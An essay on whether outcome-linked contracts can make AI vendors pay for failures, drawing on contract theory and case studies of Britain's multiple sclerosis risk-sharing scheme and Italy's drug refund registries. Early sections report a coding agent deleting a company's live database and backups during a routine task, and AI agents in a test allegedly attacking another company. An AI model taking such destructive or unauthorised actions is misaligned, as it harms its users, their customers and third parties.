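# Can outcome-linked contracts make AI vendors bear the costs of their systems' failures?

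## How tying a vendor's pay to results is meant to work

An outcome-linked contract ties some of a seller's pay to a measured result of using the product. A drug maker might refund a hospital when a medicine does not work, or a software company might charge only for the customer questions that its chatbot resolves. Drug and device makers have signed such contracts for more than twenty years. AI vendors (firms that sell AI systems or services, whether or not they built the underlying model) now offer them too, although most buyers still pay in other ways. Tom Coshow, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that 19% of services buyers use outcome-based pricing, and that its rise is so far "more buzz than reality".

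Outcome-linked contracts give a vendor a reason to prevent failures by making it lose money when its system fails, and the vendor usually knows more than the buyer about how to prevent them. Whether such contracts can make AI vendors bear the costs of their systems' failures depends on how much money the vendor loses and which failures trigger the loss.

A case from April 2026 shows what can happen without such a contract. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent hit a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), drawing on the founder's account, reports that this erased the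 live customer database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the outage lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Meanwhile, the car rental firms rebuilt their bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

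Anysphere's standard fees, which its *Pricing Policy* lists as subscription, platform and usage fees, do not depend on results. Under its current *Terms of Service*, fees are non-refundable, and a user who lets the agent run code without review takes on the risk of outages and data loss. The terms also include a liability cap, a limit on the total damages one party can owe the other, set at the customer's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Cursor's Pro plan cost $20 a month in 2025, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift*, so a customer who had paid only that could recover at most $120. Companies with a negotiated master agreement have different terms, and PocketOS may have been one of them.

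### Four arrangements

People use "outcome-based" for several kinds of deal that expose the vendor to quite different losses.

Under *pay per result*, the vendor charges only when the agreed result occurs. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, charges for each query that its AI resolves from start to finish. Its president told CIO Dive that Zendesk does not count a query as resolved if a human has to finish the last tenth of the job.

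Under *payback after failure*, the buyer pays first, and the seller returns some or all of the money if the product misses the agreed result. The buyer usually has to show that a failure occurred. HP is developing a similar arrangement for its software for managing office computers, with a fee per seat and guarantees about support tickets and equipment savings. Most early customers will not have those options until mid-to-late 2027.

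Under a *share of savings*, the vendor receives a fraction of the difference between a baseline and what the buyer actually spent. The baseline is an estimate of what the buyer would have spent without the vendor's system, so an error in it can greatly change the vendor's pay. HP's Faisal Masud described a hypothetical customer whose AI analysis cuts a $50 million equipment purchase to $35 million. A vendor with a 10% share would earn $1.5 million. But if the customer would have spent only $40 million without the analysis, the saving is $5 million and the vendor should earn $500,000.

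Finally, a *warranty* is a promise that the product will work, backed by repair or compensation, and an *indemnity* is a promise to cover specified losses or legal claims that fall on the other party. Anysphere's standard terms disclaim all warranties. Their indemnity requires the customer to cover Anysphere's losses from, among other things, misuse of the service.

Only a warranty or indemnity can make the vendor cover the damage that a failure causes. Suppose a $1,000 job fails and causes the buyer $50,000 of losses. If the vendor is paid per result, it earns nothing, but the buyer is still $50,000 worse off. A full refund has the same effect, slightly later. If the vendor is paid a share of savings, its pay falls only if the $50,000 shows up in the spending that the contract counts. Under these three arrangements, the vendor risks only its pay, which has no particular relation to the size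 of the harm.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported that when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy, courts, regulators and insurers make the business that deployed it pay. A vendor paid per resolution might even collect its fee for the invented answer, since a customer who believes it has no reason to ask for a human.

### How much money has to be at risk

Suppose a vendor can take a precaution, such as an extra check before its agent deletes anything, at a cost of *c* per job. The job fails with probability *p0* without the precaution and *p1*, which is lower, with it. If the job fails, someone detects the failure with probability *q*, and the vendor then loses *F*, the fee at risk, which is the most it can lose under the contract for missing the agreed result.

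A careless vendor expects to lose q × F × p0. A careful one expects to lose q × F × p1, and also spends c. The precaution therefore pays for the vendor only if

q × F × (p0 − p1) ≥ c.

Now let *H* be the whole harm that a failure does, to the buyer and to everyone else. Counting all those losses, the precaution is worth taking if

H × (p0 − p1) ≥ c.

Suppose that care lowers the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a failure does $50,000 of harm, the precaution costs $100, and the buyer detects 80% of failures. The precaution then prevents $500 of expected harm for $100, so the vendor ought to take it. With a $1,000 fee at risk, though, the vendor's expected gain is 0.8 × $1,000 × 0.01, or $8, which is far less than the $100 cost. The fee at risk would have to reach $12,500 before the precaution paid for itself for the vendor.

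Even putting $12,500 at risk secures only this one precaution. A different check that had the same effect but cost $300 would still be well worth having, but the vendor would skip it unless $37,500 were at risk. For the vendor to weigh every precaution as society would, q × F has to equal H, which here means a fee at risk of $62,500. That is more than the harm because the penalties for detected failures have to make up for the undetected ones.

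False alarms also weaken the incentive. If the measurement wrongly records a failure in a fraction *r* of the jobs that went well, the vendor's gain from care becomes (q − r) × F × (p0 − p1). With r at 10%, the gain drops from $8 to $7. If r equaled q, the gain would be zero however large the fee at risk, because the vendor would be just as likely to lose the fee whether its work succeeded or failed.

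F is zero in a contract whose price doesn't depend on results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that the two usual ways of charging for AI also reward the wrong things. Payment per token (the small chunk of text that language models process) can reward wordiness, and a subscription can reward cheaper, lower-quality work, including the use of a cheaper model without telling the customer. As preliminary evidence, they cite a drop in the performance of Anthropic's Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the drop to letting the model determine how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. The mechanism is plausible, but I would not rely on this example, because the same changes also made the tool faster, which many customers want.

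Vendors also face pressure from outside the contract. A vendor whose product destroys databases loses customers, however it charges. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen accept that if AI providers compete mainly on performance, payment for computing may remain the norm. But reputation works best when buyers can see failures and tell whose fault they were, and a contract needs the same information.

### Signals about effort

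Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out what information a contract should use. A principal (here the buyer) hires an agent (the vendor), who chooses a level of effort that the principal cannot see. The outcome depends on both that effort and luck. This creates moral hazard, which means taking too little care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot see the care taken. If the principal could see effort, a fixed fee for an agreed level of effort would be enough. When the principal can see only the outcome, pay has to vary with it, so the agent bears some of the risk of bad luck.

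Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. In the numerical version, when effort is visible, the best contract pays a flat ¼ and the repairman supplies an effort of 1. When only the running time *x* is visible, the best contract pays (¼ + x/2)², so an immediate breakdown earns him 1/16, and his effort falls to ½. Hidden effort leaves both sides worse off even under the best possible contract.

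Holmstrom then adds a component that the repairman cannot influence. If the owner can find out which component broke, the best contract pays the repairman more, for the same running time, when the fault lay outside his control. More generally, an extra signal can make both sides better off if and only if it provides information about effort that the outcome does not. A signal *y* is worthless when the joint probability density of the outcome *x* and *y*, given effort *a*, splits into g(x, y) × h(x, a), because effort then appears only in the factor without *y*.

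In the PocketOS case, the outage alone would have been a poor basis for charging Anysphere, because Railway's storage design helped determine how much data was lost. A log showing whether the agent asked permission before deleting the volume would have been better evidence of the vendor's care. Attribution, the problem of deciding how much of a result the product caused, arises as often in medical contracts as in software contracts.

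In Holmstrom's model, even a noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect, but Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb later showed that the gains from greater precision can fall towards zero. Holmstrom also suggests reducing the cost of monitoring by investigating only after a bad outcome or checking at random. If a check reveals effort exactly and penalties can be very high, even very rare checks are enough, because a large F makes up for a small q. But the penalty cannot usefully rise above what the vendor can pay or has agreed to pay, which limits this approach.

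### Work that nobody measures

Most products have to do several things well, and a contract rarely measures all of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing from their teaching in favour of whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing test answers to students to improve her own rating. She was gaming the outcome metric (the measurement that decides whether the seller has delivered), which means raising it without producing the benefit it stands for.

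Their model gives the agent a limited stock of attention to divide between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the agent does not mind risk, the best rate of pay for each unit of measured work is

B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22).

B1 is the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured work, and B2 is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction, calculated from the agent's costs, is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose one more closed support ticket is worth $3, one more unit of accuracy is worth $5, and each extra ticket lowers accuracy by half a unit. The best bonus per ticket is then $0.50. If a unit of accuracy were worth more than $6, any bonus would do harm.

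In the extreme case, the best contract has no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot, and assume the job is worthless without that attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus only on the schedule, so a fixed fee works better, even if the contractor does not mind risk. They use this to explain why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design.

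The fixed fee works in the model because the contractor is assumed to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and to divide it willingly as the client prefers. That assumption is believable of a person who takes some pride in the job, but an AI vendor saves money on every computation it skips and may be less willing. A flat fee could therefore leave the buyer with poor accuracy as well as slow service. The more promising remedy is to measure quality alongside quantity, as manufacturers tend to do when they pay by the piece.

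### When the buyer can also prevent the failure

This section has so far assumed that the vendor alone controls the risk. In the PocketOS case, at least three companies had some control over it. The founder blamed Railway more than the coding agent, because Railway's system accepted a destructive command without confirmation and kept backups on the same volume as the original data. Many people who read his account blamed PocketOS for giving an agent that much access.

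Economists call this double moral hazard, and they have studied it mostly through warranties. Coricelli and Luini's *Double Moral Hazard* describes a model by Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross in which the chance that a product works depends on the quality the seller builds in and the care the buyer takes afterwards. Neither can observe the other's contribution. A full warranty gives the buyer little reason to be careful, but without any warranty the seller has little reason to build well. This is one explanation for why warranties usually cover only part of the loss.

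In an extension of the earlier example, the vendor and the buyer can each take a precaution that lowers the chance of a $50,000 failure by one percentage point, and every failure is detected. If each precaution costs $100, each side must bear at least $10,000 of the loss to have a financial reason to act, so any split between 20/80 and 80/20 works. If each costs $300, each side must bear at least $30,000. Both precautions are still worth taking, but no split of a $50,000 loss can make both sides bear that much.

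Coricelli and Luini describe one way around this, drawn from work by Kambhu, in which one side pays more than the other receives and a third party takes the difference. In the example, the vendor would pay $30,000 after a failure, the buyer would receive $20,000, and the third party would take the remaining $10,000, so each side would bear $30,000. A contract can also reward the buyer directly for taking care. VerifiedThreat, a cybersecurity firm, gives customers credits against their bills when they fix the problems that its agents find.

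Cooper and Ross (1988) show in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* that, under certain conditions, a warranty can also get both seller and buyer to take the right amount of care if its coverage changes between two periods. As Coricelli and Luini explain it, the seller fixes quality once, at the factory, while the buyer's care matters for as long as the product lasts, so generous cover for a short time suits both. They doubt that the result is robust. It also fits AI services badly, because a vendor can change the model behind a service at any time, even long after a short warranty has run out.

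### What to ask of each contract

These ideas suggest what to look for in a contract, beginning with what triggers payment. The trigger might be a closed ticket, a lower bill or a healthier patient. Some of these track the benefit the buyer wanted more closely than others, and the looser the link, the more room there is for gaming. It also matters who measures the results, because a vendor that keeps the logs and counts its own successes has some control over *q*, the chance that a failure is discovered.

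The fee at risk can also be small relative to the harm, as in the worked example, where it was one-fiftieth as large. Delay further reduces its present value. At an interest rate of 8%, a penalty due in ten years is worth less than half its face value today, so the penalty needed to justify the $100 precaution rises from $12,500 to about $27,000.

Tying a vendor's pay to results can compensate the buyer, but a failure can also harm people who bought nothing from the vendor. The car rental firms that spent days rebuilding their bookings were customers of PocketOS, so a refund from Anysphere to PocketOS would not by itself have paid them anything. Some failures involve no sale at all. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reported in November that California's attorney general was suing OpenAI after 700 of its AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a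 company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a test, so no buyer had a fee to withhold, and Hugging Face pays for the cleanup.

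## Britain's multiple sclerosis scheme: a result that took ten years to measure

In 2002 the British government agreed to buy multiple sclerosis drugs from four companies on terms that tied the drugs' prices to how patients fared over the next ten years. Multiple sclerosis damages the nervous system. It usually begins with relapses, from which patients recover at least partly, and disability builds up over decades. The drugs were three versions of interferon beta (sold as Avonex, Betaferon and Rebif) and glatiramer acetate (Copaxone). Trials lasting two or three years had shown that the drugs cut relapses by about 30%, but nobody knew whether they delayed serious disability in the long run.

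In January 2002 the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether treatments are worth their cost, decided against all four drugs. It judged them by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full quality. In *Modelling the cost effectiveness of interferon beta and glatiramer acetate*, the study behind NICE's cost model, Chilcott, McCabe and colleagues thought the drugs were unlikely to cost less than £40,000 per QALY.

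Patients, doctors and the companies objected. Some local NHS bodies already paid for the drugs and others refused, so access depended on where a patient lived. NICE asked the Department of Health and the companies to find a cost-effective way to supply the drugs, and they came up with the scheme. In *The unintended consequences of NICE*, the neurologist Gavin Giovannoni describes it as a political solution meant to protect NICE from a legal challenge.

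According to Fierce Pharma's *What if NICE's risk-sharing deals don't work?*, the NHS would pay about £8,000 a year for each patient while doctors tracked patients' disability. Every two years, analysts would compare the results with a target. If the results missed it by more than an agreed margin, the price would change to bring the cost back to £36,000 per QALY or less. Published accounts put the margin at either 10% or 20%.

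Suppose a course of treatment costs £18,000 and should produce half a QALY, or £36,000 per QALY. If it produces only a quarter of a QALY, the price has to fall to £9,000 to keep the same cost per QALY. The real calculation was harder because it used the patients' records to date to project costs and benefits over 20 years.

### From an examination to a price

The outcome metric was based on a yearly examination in which a neurologist scored each patient on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS). The scale runs in half-point steps from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from multiple sclerosis). At 6, a patient needs a stick to walk 100 metres. To calculate QALYs, analysts then converted each score into a "utility", a measure of quality of life on which full health counts as 1.

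Recruitment went well. Pickin, Cooper and colleagues reported in *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (2009) that 71 specialist centres prescribed the drugs to 6,577 patients between May 2002 and April 2005, and that 5,560 of them agreed to be monitored. But the scores were noisy. When two clinicians examined the same patient, their exact agreement had a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Allowing them to differ by a full point raised kappa to 0.85. Annual reviews were available for 88% of patients who had been in the study for at least a year, but for only 72% of those in it for three.

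The change the scheme had to detect was small by comparison. Patients with relapsing disease worsened by an average of 0.125 points a year, so a patient worsening at that rate would take four years to move one half-point step. Individual scores also moved in both directions, and 913 patients improved overall while 1,195 got worse.

Averaging thousands of scores removes much of this noise because random errors mostly cancel out. The standard error of the 0.125 figure was only 0.016, so the average decline was clearly real. But no one could have learned from a larger group how fast the same patients would have declined without the drugs.

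### Why a simple before-and-after comparison fails

Comparing relapse rates before and after treatment can be misleading. Patients averaged 1.43 relapses a year before treatment and 0.66 in the year before their first annual review, a fall of 54%. Much of that fall could have happened without any drug. British guidelines reserved the drugs for people who had suffered at least two relapses in the past two years, so patients tended to start treatment after an unusually bad spell. People selected at their worst usually do better afterwards by chance alone, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

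To see how large the effect can be, suppose that every patient averages one relapse a year and that the number varies only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Patients who had two or more relapses in the past two years will have averaged about 1.46 a year, but without treatment they will average one next year. The British patients had averaged 1.43 a year in the two years before they joined. On these assumptions, chance accounts for the drop from 1.43 to 1, and the drugs account only for the drop from 1 to 0.66, or about a third. That is close to the 30% reduction in the trials, which compared the drugs with a placebo.

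The close match is partly a coincidence, since real patients differ in how often they relapse, and the doctors counted relapses differently before and after treatment began. But a contract that paid for the fall in relapses would still have paid the companies for much improvement that would have happened without the drugs. The scheme based the drugs' prices on disability instead. Disability scores can also overstate the drugs' benefit, because some patients may have been recovering from a relapse when neurologists first scored them.

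The usual remedy is a control group of similar patients who go untreated over the same period and are subject to the same chance changes. The scheme had no such group. Many patients and doctors would have refused a trial that left some people untreated, since the drugs were already known to reduce relapses. The companies would not accept a trial that randomly assigned patients to one of their drugs. Such a trial could have shown whether one drug worked better than another, but not whether any of them worked better than no treatment.

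The baseline therefore had to come from records of Canadian patients who had the disease before the drugs were widely available. How much of the outcome could be attributed to the drugs depended on how closely those patients resembled the British ones and on how the analysts used the records.

### The first result and the dispute of 2010

The first analysis appeared in December 2009, more than seven years after the scheme began. In *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme*, Boggild, Palace and colleagues (2009) took records of untreated patients from Ontario and reduced their rate of decline by the benefit the original trials had led them to expect from the drugs. They then compared this prediction with the British patients' condition after two years. The shortfall was 113% of the expected benefit, and anything above 100% meant that treated patients had done worse than untreated ones.

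But this result depended heavily on the method. The main analysis applied a "no improvement" rule to patients' scores. If two patients both start at 4, and one moves to 5 while the other moves to 3, their average change is zero. But if the rule treats the improvement as no change, the average becomes a worsening of half a point. Almost as many patients improved as worsened, so the rule had a large effect. Using the raw starting scores turned the shortfall of 113% into a result 72% better than expected. A different way of filling in missing scores raised the shortfall to 156%. The researchers concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were cost-effective.

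The rules provided for a price review every two years, but the companies' prices did not change. According to Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, the NHS went on paying close to full price, and the responsible committee called it "premature at this stage to reach any decision about re-pricing the drugs".

In June 2010 the *BMJ* published four papers about the scheme. The health economist James Raftery estimated that it cost £50 million a year, perhaps double that, and suggested it might be the most expensive publicly funded health study anywhere. At the lower figure, seven years of treatment would have cost about £350 million before anyone published a result. In *Continuing the multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme is unjustified* (2010), McCabe, Chilcott and colleagues examined the reasons given for leaving prices alone. Several of these researchers had worked on the monitoring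 study before another organisation took it over, so they knew the scheme well but were not disinterested.

Two neurologists, Neil Scolding and Alastair Compston, replied in defence of the scheme. Compston accepted that the results were "resoundingly negative". Scolding argued that they deserved little weight because they came from a single study that had no randomisation or blinding, used a historical control group and measured disability poorly. The Department of Health's position was similar to the researchers'. It reported that the scheme's scientific advisory group was working on the methods, and pointed out that patients had gained better access to the drugs.

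Straight Statistics found Scolding's argument "breathtaking", because all the parties had agreed to this protocol at the start. That is a fair complaint about the contract, since a measurement too weak to justify a price cut was also too weak to justify the full price, which the NHS was paying while it waited. But later work supports Scolding on the science. When researchers reanalysed the year-two results with a better comparison group, treated patients were 0.22 EDSS points better off than untreated ones, close to the 0.25 points found in a review of randomised trials. If the government had enforced the contract in 2009, it would probably have penalised the companies because of a misleading result.

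Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* reported Raftery's complaint that NICE was comparing newer multiple sclerosis drugs with the four in the scheme, which NICE itself had found too expensive. A new drug could then look like good value mainly because the existing ones were poor value. A wrong price in the scheme could therefore lead to overpaying for later drugs that the contract did not cover.

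### A new comparison and two more results

The researchers replaced the Ontario records because the disability scores in them were smoothed versions of the neurologists' original observations. In their place, they used records of 978 patients in British Columbia who had met similar criteria for treatment between 1980 and 1995. They also added a second statistical model to check the first.

The original Markov model used the probability that a patient moves from one score to another within a year. Suppose the Canadian records show that 20% of untreated patients with a score of 3 move to 4 in a year and the rest stay at 3. The model then predicts that British patients starting at 3 would average 3.2 a year later without treatment. If they average 3.1 on the drugs, the difference of 0.1 counts as the drugs' effect. The new multilevel model instead estimates a curve for the average patient's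 decline and allows individuals to vary around it.

Duddy and Palace's *The UK Risk-Sharing Scheme for interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* reports that the drugs met their target at year six. To be cost-effective, they had to reduce the loss of utility by 38%, and both models put the reduction at about 42%. MDedge's *Interferon beta, glatiramer acetate prove effective for relapsing MS* gives the treated patients' loss on the Markov model as 58.5% of the untreated loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.2% to 62.8%. The target was 62% or less, so the drugs passed narrowly, and the top of the interval was slightly above the target.

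The final analysis, *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (Palace, Duddy and colleagues, 2018), came out in September 2018, sixteen years after the scheme began. Palace and colleagues followed 4,862 patients for an average of 8.7 years and estimated that treatment delayed the need for a walking stick by about four years. They also estimated that it reduced utility loss by 23% or 24%, depending on the model. Among patients who had started with the relapsing form, the group for which the scheme set prices, the reduction was 24% on the multilevel model and 31% on the Markov model. Both figures fall short of the 38% used at year six, although Palace and colleagues give no target for year ten. They explain the price rule but report no change in any price.

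The models' results differed much more for disability itself. The multilevel model showed 28% less worsening than without treatment, while the Markov model showed only 7% less. The Markov model assumes that the chance of moving from one score to another stays the same however long a patient has been in the study. When the researchers allowed that chance to differ between the first two years and the rest, the Markov estimate rose from 7% to 24%. The gap between the models was widest among the 647 patients who already needed a stick at the start. The Markov model showed these patients worsening more than twice as fast as they would have without treatment, while the multilevel model showed them worsening 37% more slowly.

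These gaps matter less for the price because it depended on utility, where the two models largely agreed. There is also fairly strong evidence that the drugs did some good. The Canadian data correctly predicted how a group of untreated Welsh patients would fare over ten years, so the apparent benefit is less likely to reflect milder disease in British patients. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, which makes it a poor basis for a price. Even the pass at year six was fragile. When Palace and colleagues recalculated that year's result under the rules of the final analysis, which kept patients in the results after they switched to other drugs, the multilevel model showed a 38% reduction, exactly the target.

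### Who ran the measurement

Pickin and colleagues write that the companies helped govern the scheme, alongside the Department of Health, because its results could cost them money. When the monitoring work came up for tender again, the Sheffield-led team that had run it chose not to apply because it was unhappy with the proposed terms for data access and the right to publish. Parexel, a contract research organisation, took over.

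As a safeguard, an independent scientific group approved the plan for the final analysis, and company representatives could only observe the group's meetings. Palace and colleagues state that the companies had no role in collecting the data, analysing it or writing the paper. A public research programme paid for the multilevel model, which academics at the University of Bristol ran. However, the companies paid four-fifths of the scheme's administrative costs, and the two neurologists who led the clinical side had accepted support from all four companies to attend conferences.

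Like the companies, almost everyone else involved had a reason to keep the drugs available. The Department of Health had negotiated the deal, and one of its officials who took part also co-wrote the two-year and ten-year analyses. The MS Trust, a charity that had campaigned for NHS funding and appealed against NICE's decision, ran the scheme from day to day. According to Straight Statistics, McCabe and colleagues blamed this arrangement for the slow publication of the first results. The local NHS bodies that paid most of the bills, and so stood to gain most from a price cut, had no seat on the advisory group.

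None of this shows that anyone distorted the results. The researchers had good reasons for replacing the Ontario data, and they published the unfavourable first analysis. But they changed the comparison after seeing that it went against the companies, and Palace, Bregenzer and colleagues (*UK Multiple Sclerosis Risk-sharing Scheme*), who developed the new plan, included staff of both Parexel and the Department of Health. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a change was necessary or merely convenient. The problem is common in such deals. *Risk sharing arrangements for pharmaceuticals* (Adamski, Godman and colleagues, 2010), a review written largely by people who work for European health authorities and insurers, lists conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency among its main concerns, and notes that few schemes had been evaluated. Pickin and colleagues support risk sharing only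 if the research is independent of the parties.

### What a ten-year wait does to incentives

Pickin and colleagues describe a scheme in which the price can vary but the drug's effectiveness is fixed. Such a scheme can help find the right price, but it does little to encourage better products. The companies had finished developing these drugs before they signed, so there was almost no precaution left to take. This means *p0* and *p1* in the earlier formula were nearly the same, and even a very large penalty could not have made the drugs work better.

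The companies could still have helped patients use the drugs well, and they did contribute to the cost of nurses. On the Markov model, patients who stayed on treatment throughout worsened 27% more slowly than predicted, while those who stopped at some point worsened 23% faster than predicted. This doesn't prove that better support would have helped, since people may stop taking a drug because they are already getting worse. A company whose price depends on the outcome can also improve its position by arguing about the comparison group, which may well be cheaper than supporting patients.

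A seller's willingness to sign an outcome-linked contract can also be evidence of what it believes about its product, since a company that doubts its drug should be reluctant to accept a harsh penalty for failure. But all four companies in this scheme had good reason to sign even if they doubted their drugs, because the alternative was NICE's refusal and the penalty was a possible price cut some years away.

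Delay also helped the seller more directly. The scheme's main remedy was a new price, which does little about money already spent, unlike the refunds for individual patients that other health systems have used. Each year without a decision was another year of sales at close to the old price. A penalty matters less to a company the later it comes, and this price cut would also have applied to a shrinking market, because by the time of the final analysis doctors often preferred newer drugs. Such a contract may affect incentives mainly through future products, if companies expect the next buyer to measure lasting benefit and act on the result.

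Unlike these drug makers, an AI vendor can keep improving its system after the sale, and a penalty could give it a reason to do so. But the penalty has to come soon enough for the vendor to connect it to something it did. A result measured after ten years would concern a model that the vendor had probably replaced many times.

Measuring sooner would have overstated the drugs' lasting benefit. In the multilevel model, patients with the relapsing form had lost 72% less utility than expected after two years, but only 24% less after ten. A contract that fixed the price permanently at year two would have rewarded the companies for a benefit that mostly faded, even if it had used the better comparison group. Where early results are a poor guide to later ones, a buyer could pay part of the price at once and hold the rest until the later results are in, so that the seller has less to gain from delay.

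## Refunds when a medicine fails: Italy's registries and American gene therapies

Assessing thousands of patients as a group took ten years in Britain's multiple sclerosis scheme. In Italy, a hospital can claim a refund from the manufacturer for each patient who has not responded to a drug by an agreed date. The Italian Medicines Agency, AIFA, made its first such deal in 2006 and negotiates them along with the price of each drug.

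The system depends on registries, which are online records of every patient who receives a particular drug for a particular disease. *L’uso dei farmaci in Italia* (2026), AIFA's annual report on medicine use, describes the steps. The health service pays for the drug only if a doctor enters details showing that the patient qualifies. A pharmacist records each pack handed over, and the doctor records how the patient is doing at set dates. If the patient's response falls below the threshold, the hospital files a claim and the manufacturer pays.

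AIFA usually takes the threshold from the drug's main clinical trials. For a cancer drug, the threshold might be no tumour growth on a scan after two months. Suppose the scan shows growth, and the patient has by then received €12,000 worth of the drug. The manufacturer returns the whole €12,000 under *payment by result*, but only part of it under *risk sharing*, usually half, according to Xoxi, Facey and Cicchetti (2021), in *The Evolution of AIFA Registries to Support Managed Entry Agreements*.

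AIFA has also tried withholding payment until a treatment works. In 2013 and 2015, it proposed paying for two drugs only after they had worked, but it never put either deal into effect, apparently for administrative reasons. In 2019, it began paying for two cell therapies for blood cancer in instalments that continued only while the patient was still responding. AIFA no longer uses either method.

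Manufacturers pay for the registry software, but AIFA controls it and doctors judge how patients respond, so manufacturers do not measure their own results. But a doctor who thinks a patient is getting some benefit may hesitate to record a failure that would end the funded treatment.

### How much money came back

*Financial Outcomes of Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in Italy* (Trotta, Guerrizio and colleagues, 2023) adds up what manufacturers returned between 2019 and 2021 for 62 medicines, 53 of them for cancer or immune disorders. The researchers, mostly from AIFA itself, compared deals that depended on patients' outcomes with purely financial ones, in which the manufacturer might discount every patient's treatment or pay for doses beyond an agreed limit, whether or not the patient gets better.

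| Type of deal | Medicines | Spending | Money returned | Share of spending | Median share per medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 30 | €2.50 billion | €74.5 million | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Financial | 24 | €5.18 billion | €158.1 million | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Mixed | 8 | €1.19 billion | €94.9 million | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| All | 62 | €8.87 billion | €327.5 million | 3.7% | 3.8% |

Nearly all the outcome-based deals were payment by result, with a full refund for each failure. Even so, no medicine in that group had more than 17% of its sales refunded. The highest share under a financial deal was 33%. Across all three types, medicines with more than 10% of sales refunded mostly had below-average sales, while those with less than 5% refunded tended to have higher sales. The €327.5 million was less than 1% of what Italy's public health facilities spent on medicines over the three years.

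These medians could be too high, because Trotta and colleagues included only medicines that had produced some repayment. They could also be too low, because the team usually had to divide the repayments by a drug's total sales, including sales for diseases that the deal did not cover. For seven medicines, the team could separate the sales by disease. The median then rose to 4.8% for outcome-based deals and fell to 2.0% for financial ones, which reverses their order. Seven medicines are too few to settle which type returns more, but the reversal shows that the gap between 3.3% and 3.7% means very little.

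The delay between sale and refund matters less. Refunds arrive months later, so the refunded share can look too small when sales are growing, but the median across all deals was between 2.7% and 4.7% in each of the three years.

### Why the refunds were so small

Patients whose treatment fails early have usually received much less of the drug than patients who continue, so a payback of 3.3% under full-refund contracts can understate the share of patients for whom the drugs failed.

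In a hypothetical case, a drug costs €5,000 a month and 100 patients start it. It fails 30 of them, who stop after two months, while the other 70 take it for a year. The health service spends €300,000 on the failures and €4.2 million on the rest. A full refund for every failure returns €300,000, or 6.7% of the spending, although the drug failed 30% of the patients. If the drug sells equally well for a disease the deal doesn't cover, the refund drops to 3.3% of total sales. The median payback is therefore compatible with a high failure rate.

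Lenient thresholds could have the same effect. When a drug is new, AIFA has little evidence to decide what counts as a response or when to check for it. If the check comes after two months, a patient who relapses in the third month counts as a success. Trotta and colleagues suggest that revising the thresholds as evidence accumulates could increase refunds, and they recommend resolving the clinical doubts within three to five years.

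Hospitals may also fail to claim money they are owed. Since 2012, Italian law has required a yearly check that each region has set up procedures for obtaining refunds. Xoxi and colleagues found few missing forms in AIFA's first three reports on closed registries, which covered two prostate cancer drugs, with medians between 0.4% and 3.3%. That is reassuring about those drugs, although only one of the three registries had used payment by result.

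According to AIFA, Lombardy received €2.37 million in payment-by-result refunds in 2025, about half the national total, while Veneto received €78,000. Lombardy has roughly twice as many people as Veneto but received 30 times as much. Some patients travel to Lombardy's hospitals for treatment, and a few large settlements could distort a single year's total. But differences in how well the drugs worked are unlikely to account for most of such a large gap. An obvious possibility is that Veneto claims a smaller share of the refunds it is owed.

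Manufacturers may also have raised their prices because they expected to pay refunds. Suppose a company wants to earn an average of €50,000 per patient and expects its medicine to fail in 20% of patients. It can charge €62,500, refund the full price for the failures, and still average €50,000. The buyer saves nothing on average, but it gains some protection because it pays an average of only €37,500 if the medicine fails in 40% of patients. The manufacturer still loses €62,500 for each failure, so the higher price doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent failures. An AI vendor that charges only for successful tasks can set its price in the same way.

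The Italian figures don't show how often this happened. *A Proposal for Value-Based Managed Entry Agreements* (Xoxi, Rumi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that agreements lowered manufacturers' proposed prices by an average of 27.4%. That is weak evidence of a saving, because a company that expects to be bargained down has reason to propose a higher price. Trotta and colleagues used the prices hospitals paid after confidential discounts, but they could not know what those prices would have been without the refund terms.

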